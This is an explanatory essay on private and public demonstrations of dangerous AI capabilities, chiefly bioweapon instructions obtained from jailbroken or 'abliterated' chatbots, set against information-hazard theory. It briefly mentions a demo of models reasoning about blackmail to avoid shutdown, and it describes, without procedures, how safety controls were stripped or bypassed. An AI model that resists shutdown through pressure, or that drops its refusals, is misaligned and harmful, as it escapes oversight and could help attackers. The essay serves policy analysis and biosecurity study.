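# Private and public demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities, with biology as the hard case

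## What is a demonstration of a dangerous AI capability?

A demonstration of a dangerous AI capability shows officials, journalists or the public an AI system doing something dangerous, in order to inform or persuade them. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, published in early 2026, describes one that a reporter watched on a laptop in late 2025. An app made by the non-profit CivAI got well-known chatbots to produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. The reporter, who was not a biologist, acknowledged being unable to tell whether the instructions would work.

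A non-expert here means a person without laboratory training in biology. This includes both lay viewers of a demonstration and novice attackers who might try to follow the instructions. Neither can easily tell a working protocol from one that only looks plausible.

CivAI calls its method "live software demonstrations" and describes the resulting evidence as incontrovertible because users can interact with it themselves. That description is fair for a cloned voice, which a listener can judge by ear, but much less fair for a virus protocol, because clicking through one shows that the chatbot answers without showing whether the answer is right.

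### How a demonstration differs from its neighbours

An evaluation is a test that measures a capability, with a stated method and a score. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks on tasks that together model the making of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading chatbots of the time. Four of 77 people in the chatbot group finished the core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the internet-only group. Because the paper gives its method and numbers, a critic can object that the comparison is weak when so few people finished.

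A demonstration usually has no score or comparison group. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argue that anyone who claims an AI system increases biological risk needs a sound account of how the system would lead to harm and a robust way to test that account. A good demonstration can make the account vivid, but it rarely tests it.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI system that gets past its safeguards, and a jailbreak report announces that someone has found one. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short paper from the audit office of the US Congress, briefly describes a case in which researchers claimed to have got past a new system's safeguards a day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon. That finding is about the safeguards. Many demonstrations also rely on a jailbreak, but the presenter wants the audience to focus on what the system produces once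 its safeguards are bypassed.

Company reports on misuse describe what real users did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents five cases in which scientists used the company's chatbot, Claude, for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic points out that evaluations give evidence of a capability but cannot establish that anyone would use it for a weapon. The five cases show actual use, but its purpose is unclear, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme.

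These categories overlap. In The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman describes a chatbot that explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and then how to release it. An AI company had hired him to test the product before launch, so the conversation began as part of a private safety test. It became a demonstration when he recounted the same conversation to a newspaper, for a different purpose and audience.

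### Uplift, baselines, hazards and safeguards

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine. Measuring it requires a baseline, meaning a comparison condition without the AI system. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the internet group was the baseline. Without that group, a reader would know only that four people with chatbots finished the core tasks, and might credit the chatbots with all four successes. Viewers of a laptop demonstration have the same problem, because nobody tries the same task with a search engine for comparison.

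Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the conflicting uses: one RAND paper counts any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute ties uplift to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for changes between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defines "real uplift" much more strictly, as raising a naïve person to the point of competently performing a complex technical task. By that standard, help that saves a trained virologist a month of work is not uplift. A statement that a study "found no uplift" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose performance was measured and on what task.

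Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may do harm or help someone to do it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his scheme, includes bare ideas and simply drawing attention to something, as well as detailed data. For recipes, accuracy matters a great deal, because a garbled protocol gives an attacker little help and an accurate one may give a lot. A lay viewer would find both equally convincing. A presenter who insists on accurate details therefore creates the hazard without making the scene more persuasive to that viewer, although a specialist in the room would notice the difference.

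Safeguards are the training, filters and account controls that make an AI system refuse dangerous requests. GAO reports that the US standards agency NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured, partly because these systems cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. This is even harder in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may ask the same question. In two of the five cases that Anthropic published, both about toxins, the company's biological filter largely did not hinder the work. Anthropic had designed the filter that way, to stop novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential while allowing research on new compounds.

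### Degrees of publicity

Presenters can also choose how much of a demonstration to release. In a closed briefing, a chosen audience sees the demonstration but takes no copy away. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes one such briefing, held beside the White House in 2023, to which the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought test tubes of unassembled ingredients. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reports a closed-door session for lawmakers and their staff in April 2026.

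Scientists who talk to journalists often set conditions. Relman asked The New York Times to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics. A more public option is redaction, which means publishing a finding with the hazardous details removed. Anthropic published its cases but withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It said it also withheld the specific biological agents, although its text names some viruses.

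| Degree of publicity | Who sees it | What they can take away | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed briefing | Invited officials, lawmakers or staff | Memories and perhaps notes, but no copy | The people in the room, and experts whom the presenter consults |
| Showing to a journalist under conditions | The journalist, and readers at second hand | The journalist may keep transcripts; readers get a description without the sensitive details | Experts to whom the journalist shows the material |
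| Redacted public report | Anyone | The findings and general method | Reviewers with access to the withheld part; others can test only the published part |
| Public interactive tool | Anyone who opens it | Their own experience, and a copy of whatever it displays | Any user, including specialists and AI companies |
| Full publication | Anyone, attackers included | The complete method and results | Any specialist able to repeat the work |

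Secrecy causes the most problems in the right-hand column. When asked about the laptop demonstration, Google told TIME that it could not verify the accuracy of research it had not been able to review. CivAI replied that independent biologists and virologists had confirmed that the steps were largely correct. Both statements may be true, and an outsider cannot weigh one against the other.

Giving the material to a journalist tells the public somewhat more than a closed briefing does. The New York Times showed its transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, some of whom found parts of them realistic or useful to a skilled attacker. Google replied that its own biologists considered the Gemini chats harmless and already public. Readers could see that specialists disagreed, but they still had no text to examine. For a redacted report, a reviewer with early access fills the role of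 the seven experts, as Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks did for Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

### Why biology is the hard case

With most other AI dangers, the presenter can show people the danger directly. CivAI cloned the voice and image of a lawmaker named Lowenthal, who told Pluribus News that the copies were "strikingly accurate" (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*). MIT AI Alignment, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a system that makes convincing phone calls in a synthetic voice, and put sample recordings online. These demonstrations can also give the people who see them some protection. Someone who has heard a cloned voice has a reason to hang up and call back on a known number, and someone who has seen a machine-written phishing message may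 look harder at the next one.

Watching a chatbot list the stages of making a pathogen does not make a person better at avoiding infection, because an infection is not a trick that one can learn to spot. AI companies, firms that sell made-to-order DNA, laboratories and public health agencies are responsible for the defences, so a public demonstration can help only indirectly, by moving them to act.

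A biological attack could also do far more harm than phishing. Phishing can do serious damage, and GAO cites an academic study in which generative AI cut the attacker's costs by more than 95 percent, but the losses fall on the people the messages deceive. An effective biological weapon could kill millions. The New York Times counts a few dozen fairly small biological attacks since 1970, including the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and reports that most experts still consider a major catastrophe unlikely. The case for special caution therefore rests on a small probability of an enormous loss. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" because of its destructive potential and the difficulty of defending against it.

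A protocol is also hard to withdraw once it has been published. A company that learns of a jailbreak can change its filters, but if someone has already published the protocol that the jailbreak produced, the change doesn't affect existing copies. Anyone who kept a copy of a working protocol can still use it. A deepfake technique is just as hard to withdraw, but people can get used to deepfakes and adjust.

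Sceptics reply that chatbots only repeat what is already on the internet. If so, publishing their answers would release nothing new, but the demonstration would also have shown nothing new, so the argument is an awkward one for a presenter to use in defence of publication. The dispute is over whether collecting scattered facts into an ordered plan is itself a form of help. Lucas Hansen, CivAI's co-founder, thinks it is. He told Gross (2025), in *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, that an average person would otherwise have to do a lot of research to piece the material together. That seems right, though the person would still have to turn the plan into a weapon.

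### From written instructions to a weapon

Someone with correct instructions must still obtain the materials, some of them rare and some sold by companies that screen their orders. They also need laboratory equipment, a place to use it, and the kind of hands-on skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. They must notice when a step has failed and work out why. If they produce a dangerous agent, they have to keep it effective and release it in a way that reaches people. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, told The New York Times that for experienced actors this last stage can be a bigger problem than making the virus.

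The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some idea of how much skill alone matters, because it removed several other obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, and as many attempts as they liked. One group used chatbots without the usual safety filters, and the other relied on the internet. About one in twenty people in each group finished the core tasks. The chatbots often gave wrong details. Their users made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones no more often, though they tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The chatbots date from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to how much current models would help a novice.

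RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on hands-on skill as a barrier, and points to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The example shows that a determined attacker can master difficult practical work, but making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses, and one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed. CivAI estimates that the number of people able to recreate a virus like polio with public resources rose from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2025. Gross reports these figures without giving a method, and Hansen himself conceded in the same article that many challenging steps would remain.

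The size of the gap depends on who is trying to cross it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and are still held back by their lack of expertise and the difficulty of physical execution. Organised groups can pool skills and facilities, so they can do more with the same information. States gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because they already have the specialists, data and laboratories.

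## What have officials been shown behind closed doors?

Since 2023, officials and lawmakers in Washington have seen several demonstrations, most of them private, of how AI systems can help with weapons. Outsiders know about the private sessions only from what presenters, organisers and a few guests published or told the press. They can usually find out who showed what to whom, but it is much harder to establish whether the material was any good.

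### The box taken to the White House

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent years warning scientists, journalists and lawmakers about the dangers of synthetic biology. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that the chatbot gave him accurate instructions and told him which raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled biological parts in test tubes and packed the tubes in a box. A colleague, whom RAND identifies as the former weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande, then carried the box into a White House meeting on biological risks.

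The meeting took place in April 2023 in a heavily secured building next to the White House, according to Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*. The box was small and black, and the officials were alarmed to learn that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Dance does not name the pathogen.

Officials could see from the test tubes that somebody had actually obtained the parts, which text on a screen could not have shown. But Esvelt, who obtained them, was a genetic engineer at a leading university. He could recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers, and he might well have chosen the same parts without it. The box was therefore fair evidence that the materials were obtainable, at least by someone in his position, but weak evidence about what a novice could do.

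Casagrande had more systematic evidence than the box. He was executive chair of Gryphon Scientific, which had been testing chatbots for AI developers since February of that year. Eight months after the White House meeting, he gave a Senate forum what he called a high-level summary of "what can be shared publicly" (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*). His team had written several dozen questions covering every stage from choosing an agent to using it. They put each question to the models at least ten times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

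This result should affect how people interpret a demonstration. A presenter who shows one accurate answer may have needed ten attempts to get it, and the audience can't tell. Unlike an expert, a novice can't weed out the bad attempts and may follow one of them.

Casagrande also described an experiment that RAND had run with his firm, in which teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had a chatbot and others had only the internet. The teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the science. He called the finding preliminary because few teams took part, and suggested that some participants had not known how to use a chatbot well. He told the senators that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish how much these models help an attacker.

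He was more worried about the next models than the current ones. His team had asked more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, of versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and those versions had done significantly worse. He thought a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and one a year later might find models that could truly aid misuse. A senator who read this would have learned about error rates, the trend and the missing comparison, though it is less memorable than a box of test tubes.

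### An argument at the Senate's AI forum

In the next episode, senators heard a claim without seeing the evidence. On 13 September 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer brought technology executives, civil rights leaders and senators together for a day to discuss AI. By Schumer's count, more than two-thirds of the Senate attended. The Associated Press, which like most of the press was kept outside, covered the meeting in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023).

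At the first AI Insight Forum in Washington, Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, criticised Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download and alter. He said that his team had stripped out Meta's safety controls in a few hours for only $800, and that the altered model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with the meeting, quoted in a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. Meta declined to comment. Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin confirm the general picture in the Center's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, where they discuss how it felt to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

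Zuckerberg's objection was about what people could already find online. Even if he was right, Harris's claim about the safety controls would still stand, since Meta had presumably added them for a reason and a few hours' work had removed them. To settle the point about the weapon, a specialist would have had to compare Llama 2's answer with what a search engine turns up. There is no report that anyone did so.

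The senators could not press either man on it during the morning session, which Schumer moderated. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained to reporters that individual members had no chance to ask questions. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California at Berkeley, told the room that OpenAI's GPT-4 had done well on the medical school entrance exam, but that this did not make it fit for medical use, which would need its own evaluation in a healthcare setting. Similarly, a model's ability to write about making a pathogen does not show that a reader could make one.

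### An exhibition in a House office building

On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation that advocated binding rules for AI, held an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building. Research groups from 14 universities brought interactive demonstrations. The organisation's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) names one member of Congress who came, Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, and says many congressional staff joined him. They tried tools that "designed new viruses", made audio deepfakes and misrepresented drone deployments.

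The phrase about viruses is the hardest part of the announcement to interpret. It could refer to software that proposes a genetic sequence, which a laboratory would still have to build and test to learn whether it did anything, or to something much simpler, such as a mock-up for visitors. The organisers did not name the tools or the universities behind them, or say what they had withheld. They also did not say whether reporters could attend, so the event may have been less private than the others.

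If the tools did propose new viruses, this was also a different danger from the one in the other cases. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, the non-profit whose laptop demonstration alarmed officials, told Gross that he sees two ways AI could add to biological threats. It could be used to engineer agents more dangerous than any that have existed, which he expects to be much less common, or it could make information about existing viruses and toxins easier to get. His own demonstration is about the second threat.

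The only reaction on record is the organisers' own. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, said that policymakers had experienced the dangers "firsthand" and that he was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to legislate. An advocacy group would probably say that about its own event regardless, so his statement is little evidence of whether Foster and the staff left impressed, sceptical or mainly interested in the deepfakes.

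### CivAI's pathogen application

CivAI's is the best documented private demonstration, because two journalists saw it and its makers talked about it freely. Hansen and his co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara, software engineers who met at a property software company, started CivAI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. At first they demonstrated fraud and disinformation: phishing emails, deepfakes, and invented news stories about polling stations closing on election day. They told Pluribus News that they had presented to staff at the US standards agency NIST, a multistate group of state lawmakers, police from the Washington area and the American Association of Retired Persons, among others. By spring 2025 they had added a demonstration about biological attacks.

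CivAI's founders handled the biology more cautiously. CivAI had shared its training tool with the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, who gave the presentation himself to election officials in the state's 15 counties. Only the founders give the biological demonstration, to avoid inspiring anyone to try what it shows.

In August 2025 Hansen showed Gross, a reporter for States Newsroom, how a jailbroken version of Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet responded to a request for instructions to recreate the polio virus. Within a few seconds it produced 13 detailed steps, some with links to manufacturers. As Gross understood it, the model drew on a few public research papers, added material of its own in places, and put the result into language a non-expert could follow.

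The TIME reporter who watched late in the same year saw an app with a friendly interface, in which a click made the model clarify any step. The app covered anthrax as well as polio. The models this time were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of them also gave what looked like instructions for a bomb and a 3D-printed gun. Both models were older than the one Gross had seen several months earlier. Neither journalist explains the change, but the app may work with several models.

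The choice of model matters because the companies had since tightened the safeguards on their newest models, which TIME describes as better at resisting jailbreaks. Someone who saw only the older pair could easily overestimate the danger of the products then on sale. Hiregowdara had told Pluribus News that he wanted policy to rest on "the actual present state of the technology." By that standard, Claude 4.0 Sonnet in August was the better example. The older models were still relevant, though, because CivAI could still get answers from them.

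Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked frightening on Hansen's laptop, but it had not reached the danger threshold in Anthropic's uplift trials. In these trials, independent experts assess how far a model could help a novice to create dangerous pathogens. Perhaps Anthropic set the threshold too high, or perhaps the output on the screen looked more useful than it was. CivAI stands by its experts' view that the steps were largely correct, and Hiregowdara adds that the models gave practical tips that people assume only laboratory experience can supply. A model can give correct steps and still score low if novices fail for other reasons.

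Before TIME published its account, CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations in Washington to the offices of lawmakers, national security officials and congressional committees. The magazine called the app a lobbying tool. Hansen and Hiregowdara had earlier presented their work as education, and Pluribus News reported that they did not pitch lawmakers on particular policies. These descriptions can both be accurate, since a group may hope to persuade its audience that a law is needed without asking for a specific one.

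Hiregowdara described a meeting with senior staff at a congressional office that dealt with national security and intelligence. The staff were shocked to see a chatbot produce detailed instructions for a biological threat. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists from a major AI company had told them that the company's guardrails prevented this kind of behaviour. This account comes from one of the presenters and doesn't name the office, the company or the model. The lobbyists' claim may have been true if they were talking about the company's latest product and the app was running an older one.

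Even so, the staff could judge the result for themselves, because nobody needs to understand virology to see a chatbot answer a question that it was supposed to refuse. A single failure is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard always works. The lobbyists' assurance was also at odds with what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying publicly. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he complained that his company kept flashing "the warning lights" about biological threats and that the world was not taking it seriously.

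### How many people could do it?

CivAI estimates that AI raised the number of people able to recreate a virus like polio from 30,000 in 2022 to 200,000 in 2025. It also projects that the number will reach 1.5 million in 2028, according to Gross. The method behind all three figures is unknown.

The figures imply that the number of capable people nearly doubles every year from 2022 to 2028. It grows a little under sevenfold in the first three years and seven and a half times in the next three, so the projection looks like the earlier growth continued with a small acceleration, though CivAI may have reached it another way. Hansen did mention that models are becoming fluent in more languages, which would add people who cannot read the scientific literature in English.

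A sound estimate of this kind would need a definition of "capable", a count of the people who already qualify, and a measurement of how many more qualify once they have a chatbot. The answer could change a great deal depending on whether "capable" includes someone who would succeed once in twenty attempts, or someone who has the skill but no access to a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tried to measure the effect of chatbots in a trial, in which people with chatbots finished the core tasks no more often than people without them. The participants were beginners, however, whereas the extra 170,000 people in CivAI's estimate could be biology graduates who lacked one or two pieces of knowledge before they had a chatbot. The trial therefore neither refutes nor supports the estimate.

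Neil Sahota, who advises the United Nations on AI, went further in the same article, saying that AI had turned bioengineering from a doctoral skill into something an ambitious high school student could do with some of the right tools. The world has far more than 200,000 such students, so he and CivAI cannot both be right unless he meant much easier work than recreating a virus.

### The House session with unrestricted models

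On 22 April 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security invited all members of the House to a closed-door session where they could question AI models themselves. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research centre that studies how terrorists adopt new technology. They brought American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. The committee called the session bipartisan and later republished a Politico report on it, in which the four members quoted are all Republicans.

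The committee and Politico both describe the models as "jailbroken", but NCITE showed something more thorough than a jailbreak. Its researchers distinguished "censored" models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, from "abliterated" ones, in which somebody has deactivated the mechanism that produces refusals. If a person downloads a model and alters the copy in this way, as Harris said his team had done with Llama 2, the company cannot undo the change by updating its filters. Members of the House were able to try several such models two and a half years after the senators heard about one.

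NCITE also gave reporters the results of a test in which its researchers asked a censored model and an abliterated one to plan an attack that would harm as many people as possible at that summer's celebration in Washington of the country's 250th anniversary. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The test isolates the effect of removing refusals, but it does not measure uplift because it did not compare either model with a search engine.

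The members asked blunt questions of their own. Andrew Garbarino of New York, the committee's chairman, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, with suggestions about where to look. Gabe Evans of Colorado said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. August Pfluger of Texas called the session "really scary". Andy Ogles of Tennessee was struck by how easily anyone could obtain most of the tools.

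According to members who attended, the session dealt largely with familiar kinds of terrorism, such as bombing the Capitol or a mass shooting. None of the reported examples was biological. The subject affects how much a viewer can conclude from an answer. A layman can judge roughly whether advice on where to find a politician makes sense, and an attacker could use it without special training. Most adults also know that an answer about a nuclear bomb is of little use without the nuclear material, which is the hard part to get. Answers about biology are easier to misjudge, because few lawmakers have any sense of how much work it takes to get from a list of steps to a live virus.

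Hiding the models' names kept the session from serving as a guide to the ones most likely to comply. But it also prevented developers from responding, and outsiders could not tell whether the models were among the strongest available or small enough to run on a laptop. CivAI, by contrast, let journalists print the models' names but withheld the instructions. This let Google respond, though only to say that it had been unable to check.

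### What the sessions have in common

| Occasion | What the audience could examine | What the public did not get | Who described the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House meeting, April 2023 | Test tubes of unassembled parts | The pathogen's name and the instructions | Bloomberg |
| Senate forum, September 2023 | Nothing beyond Harris's description | The model's answer | Two unnamed people, and senators speaking to reporters |
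| Rayburn exhibition, February 2025 | Live tools from university groups | The names of the tools and what they produced | The organiser |
| CivAI's showings, 2025 | Step-by-step answers in an app | The instructions | A co-founder of CivAI |
| House session, April 2026 | Answers to members' own questions | The names of the models | Members speaking to reporters |

All five demonstrations became public knowledge, usually with help from the people who had arranged them. CivAI's founders talked to at least three news organisations, the Center for AI Policy issued a press release, and the House committee reprinted Politico's article on its website. The hazardous details stayed private while accounts of officials' alarm circulated freely, so readers learn that a demonstration frightened someone but have little else to judge it by.

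The evidence about how officials reacted is one-sided. Most of it comes from presenters, organisers and members with an interest in the subject, who had little reason to mention a staff member who was unimpressed. Nobody seems to have asked an audience what it believed before and after, although this would have been easy to do with two dozen briefings. Zuckerberg is the only person on record as disputing a claim directly with the demonstrator who made it. He did so at the Senate forum, the only one of these occasions where the head of the company concerned is known to have been present.

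There is also no report that any of the presenters compared the AI system's answer with the results of an ordinary search. Casagrande described such a comparison to the Senate in writing, but warned that it was too small to be conclusive. The officials who saw the demonstrations had good evidence that AI systems would answer dangerous questions and, in the case of the box, that an expert could obtain the parts. But they had to take the presenter's word for how much the answers would help a non-expert.

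## Why do some groups keep biological demonstrations private?

CivAI told Gross that it keeps its pathogen demonstration from the public because it did not want to inspire anyone to do harm. The group says that it shows its software to chosen audiences and also releases versions that anyone can use, but biology is an exception to that practice.

### What CivAI shows the public instead

CivAI's website lets visitors make a deepfake image of themselves in five seconds, try AI phishing with a celebrity or fictional character, and generate fake tweets that discourage people from voting. It also shows leading models reasoning about blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Most of these demonstrations carry little risk because the visitor or a famous figure stands in for the victim. The tweets are riskier because a dishonest campaigner could post them, though he could also write his own. CivAI seems to accept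 a small risk of misuse where the possible harm is limited. A virus demonstration has no safe stand-in, because it would give a curious teacher and an attacker the same instructions.

The closest public demonstration is CivAI's *How Far Will AI Go?*, a page headed by the claim that publicly available AI systems can enable dangerous activities. Visitors choose a topic, an AI model and a language, then press a button to get step-by-step instructions. CivAI says it picked topics that are "unethical, but not meaningfully dangerous or illegal", and the opening example is how to hide an affair with a coworker.

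An affair is a harmless topic, but it does little to support the heading. A chatbot that helps someone deceive a spouse may not break any of its maker's rules, so the visitor does not learn whether it would also help with something its maker tried to prevent. CivAI tries to fill this gap with three news items. An Army veteran consulted a chatbot before the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing in January 2025, and a 16-year-old did so before a knife attack on Israeli officers that March. The third item, the only one about biology, is a warning from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that a rogue state could use AI to develop biological weapons. CivAI lists this under "Real-World Consequences", although it is a prediction.

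The page also repeats the three figures from CivAI's polio estimate, but doesn't mention polio. They appear beside the words "People who could do this", in a passage that ranges from cybercrime to physical violence, so a visitor cannot tell what "this" is. CivAI then assumes that 0.001 percent of those people would do it, which gives nobody in 2022, two people in 2026 and fifteen in 2028. If the true share were ten times as large, the estimate for 2026 would be twenty people. CivAI also describes the help that present AI gives with dangerous activities as "slight", though most viewers of the private app would probably choose a stronger word.

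### Stated and inferred reasons

Hansen gave Gross a fuller explanation of the stated reason, that demonstrations might inspire attackers. He worries about nihilists who want to "watch the world burn" and look for a precedent, which at present is public shootings. He expects many copycats after the first biological attack by such a person. Even without an attack, a demonstration could suggest biology to someone who had thought only of guns.

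CivAI also comes close to saying that it does not want to give people a method assembled from scattered facts. It explains on its public page that its choice of topics avoids "content that could enable real-world harm", and Hansen thinks that putting scattered facts in order is real help. Applying this to the private app is a small inference. Scientists who test chatbots have expressed the same concern about their own material. Esvelt and others told The New York Times that they worried about news articles giving bad actors a road map, and Dance reports that Esvelt felt some of his chats were too dangerous to share.

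CivAI probably keeps its demonstration private partly to protect the jailbreak, though it has not said so. A public app could hide the prompts on CivAI's own computers, but it would still give every visitor a chatbot with its safeguards removed, which is what an attacker wants from a jailbreak. The models' developers would then probably block the jailbreak or cut off CivAI's access. Google told TIME that it does not allow anyone to use its models in this way. By keeping the app private, CivAI can continue to use the demonstration, but the jailbreak may also work for longer unless somebody tells the developers.

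CivAI may also want to avoid advertising viruses as an easy weapon and to keep the trust of officials and developers, though both motives are inferences. If a group put virus instructions online, officials might stop inviting it and companies might stop listening to it. Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, told The New York Times that companies cannot fix a problem if no expert warns them about it. Anyone who hopes to influence companies this way has professional as well as safety reasons to be discreet.

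Paromita Pain, a media scholar at the University of Nevada, Reno, told Gross about a different danger, that people without training might cause an accident because they did not know to be careful. CivAI did not offer this as a reason for privacy, but a public app would probably reach far more curious people than malicious ones.

### Data, ideas, attention and templates

The reasons for privacy that concern misuse differ in whether the harm would come from the details, the idea itself or the publicity. Bostrom distinguishes types of information hazard along these lines, and cheating in a school exam gives a harmless example of each.

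A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a copy of the answer sheet. An idea hazard needs no details, because a pupil who has thought of writing notes inside a calculator cover can work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already available, because publicity makes it stand out among many alternatives. If a head teacher complains to the whole school that nobody checks calculator covers, pupils learn without searching what they could have noticed themselves. A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, such as an admired older pupil who cheats and gets away with it.

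A biological demonstration can carry several of the information hazards Bostrom describes. The hazardous data are the protocol. Hiregowdara told TIME that the models gave correct details down to DNA sequences and catalogue numbers, so if he is right, the app contains plenty of such data. The hazardous idea is that a chatbot could guide an amateur through making a virus, and the demonstration draws attention to one virus among many possible weapons. The clearest template would be a successful attacker, and Hansen's copycats would be imitating one. Bostrom's evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation stirs up thoughts that a dry account would not, applies to any group whose demonstrations are vivid by design.

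CivAI's practice does not quite match its stated reason. It fears inspiring people, which is mainly an idea or attention hazard, yet its founders let two news organisations describe the app, and the articles named polio and anthrax, so anyone who reads them gets the idea. CivAI has withheld the data, so keeping the app private does more to stop people from obtaining a method than to stop them from wanting one. The articles still give away less than the app would, since a magazine paragraph is less vivid and readers can't interact with it.

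*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies Bostrom's idea to life sciences research. It argues that the danger of information depends partly on who might misuse it. If the potential attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably know anything that is easy to discover, or soon will, so scientists can share it widely to help defenders with little added risk. When there are many unsophisticated attackers, sharing even an easy discovery can be dangerous because many of them would never make it alone. Chatbots are a concern largely because they might help the unsophisticated. This gives CivAI a better argument for keeping its app private than the one it offers, because the argument holds even if a specialist could find everything in the app elsewhere.

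The same authors suggest several ways to judge how hazardous a piece of information is. It is more hazardous if it adds significantly to what is already widely available. If an attacker needs several pieces, the hardest to discover is the most dangerous. Information is also especially dangerous when it makes up for something the attacker lacks. For example, a chatbot's correct, plain explanation of a technical paper might replace some training. The danger can grow over time, such as when a technique becomes much cheaper, so a group that publishes today has to consider attackers several years from now.

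When the size of a hazard is uncertain, Lewis and colleagues usually favour caution, because underestimating it would do more harm than overestimating it. But they also consider information that clarifies the size of the hazard very valuable. A controlled trial provides much more of this information than an app that shows a chatbot's answer, and researchers can publish the trial's result without including a protocol.

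Esvelt made a related complaint in 2018, well before he and his colleague alarmed officials with a box of test tubes. Researchers had assembled horsepox virus from synthetic DNA and published their methods. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Esvelt argued that this publication led to media coverage that spelled out the implications and so spread the hazardous information efficiently. He now talks to newspapers about chatbots in the hope that public scrutiny will make the products safer. The two positions are compatible if reporters leave out enough detail, but he is accepting some of the attention hazard that he once criticised.

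### The al-Zawahiri memo

A message attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, is a rare test of attention hazard because it appears to be an attacker's own account of what drew him to a weapon. Alan Cullison of The Wall Street Journal bought two computers in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller claimed they had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reproduces the message, which was on one of the computers, addressed to Atif and dated 15 April 1999. Its writer had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He considered them extremely dangerous, but admitted that his side had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how simple they were to produce.

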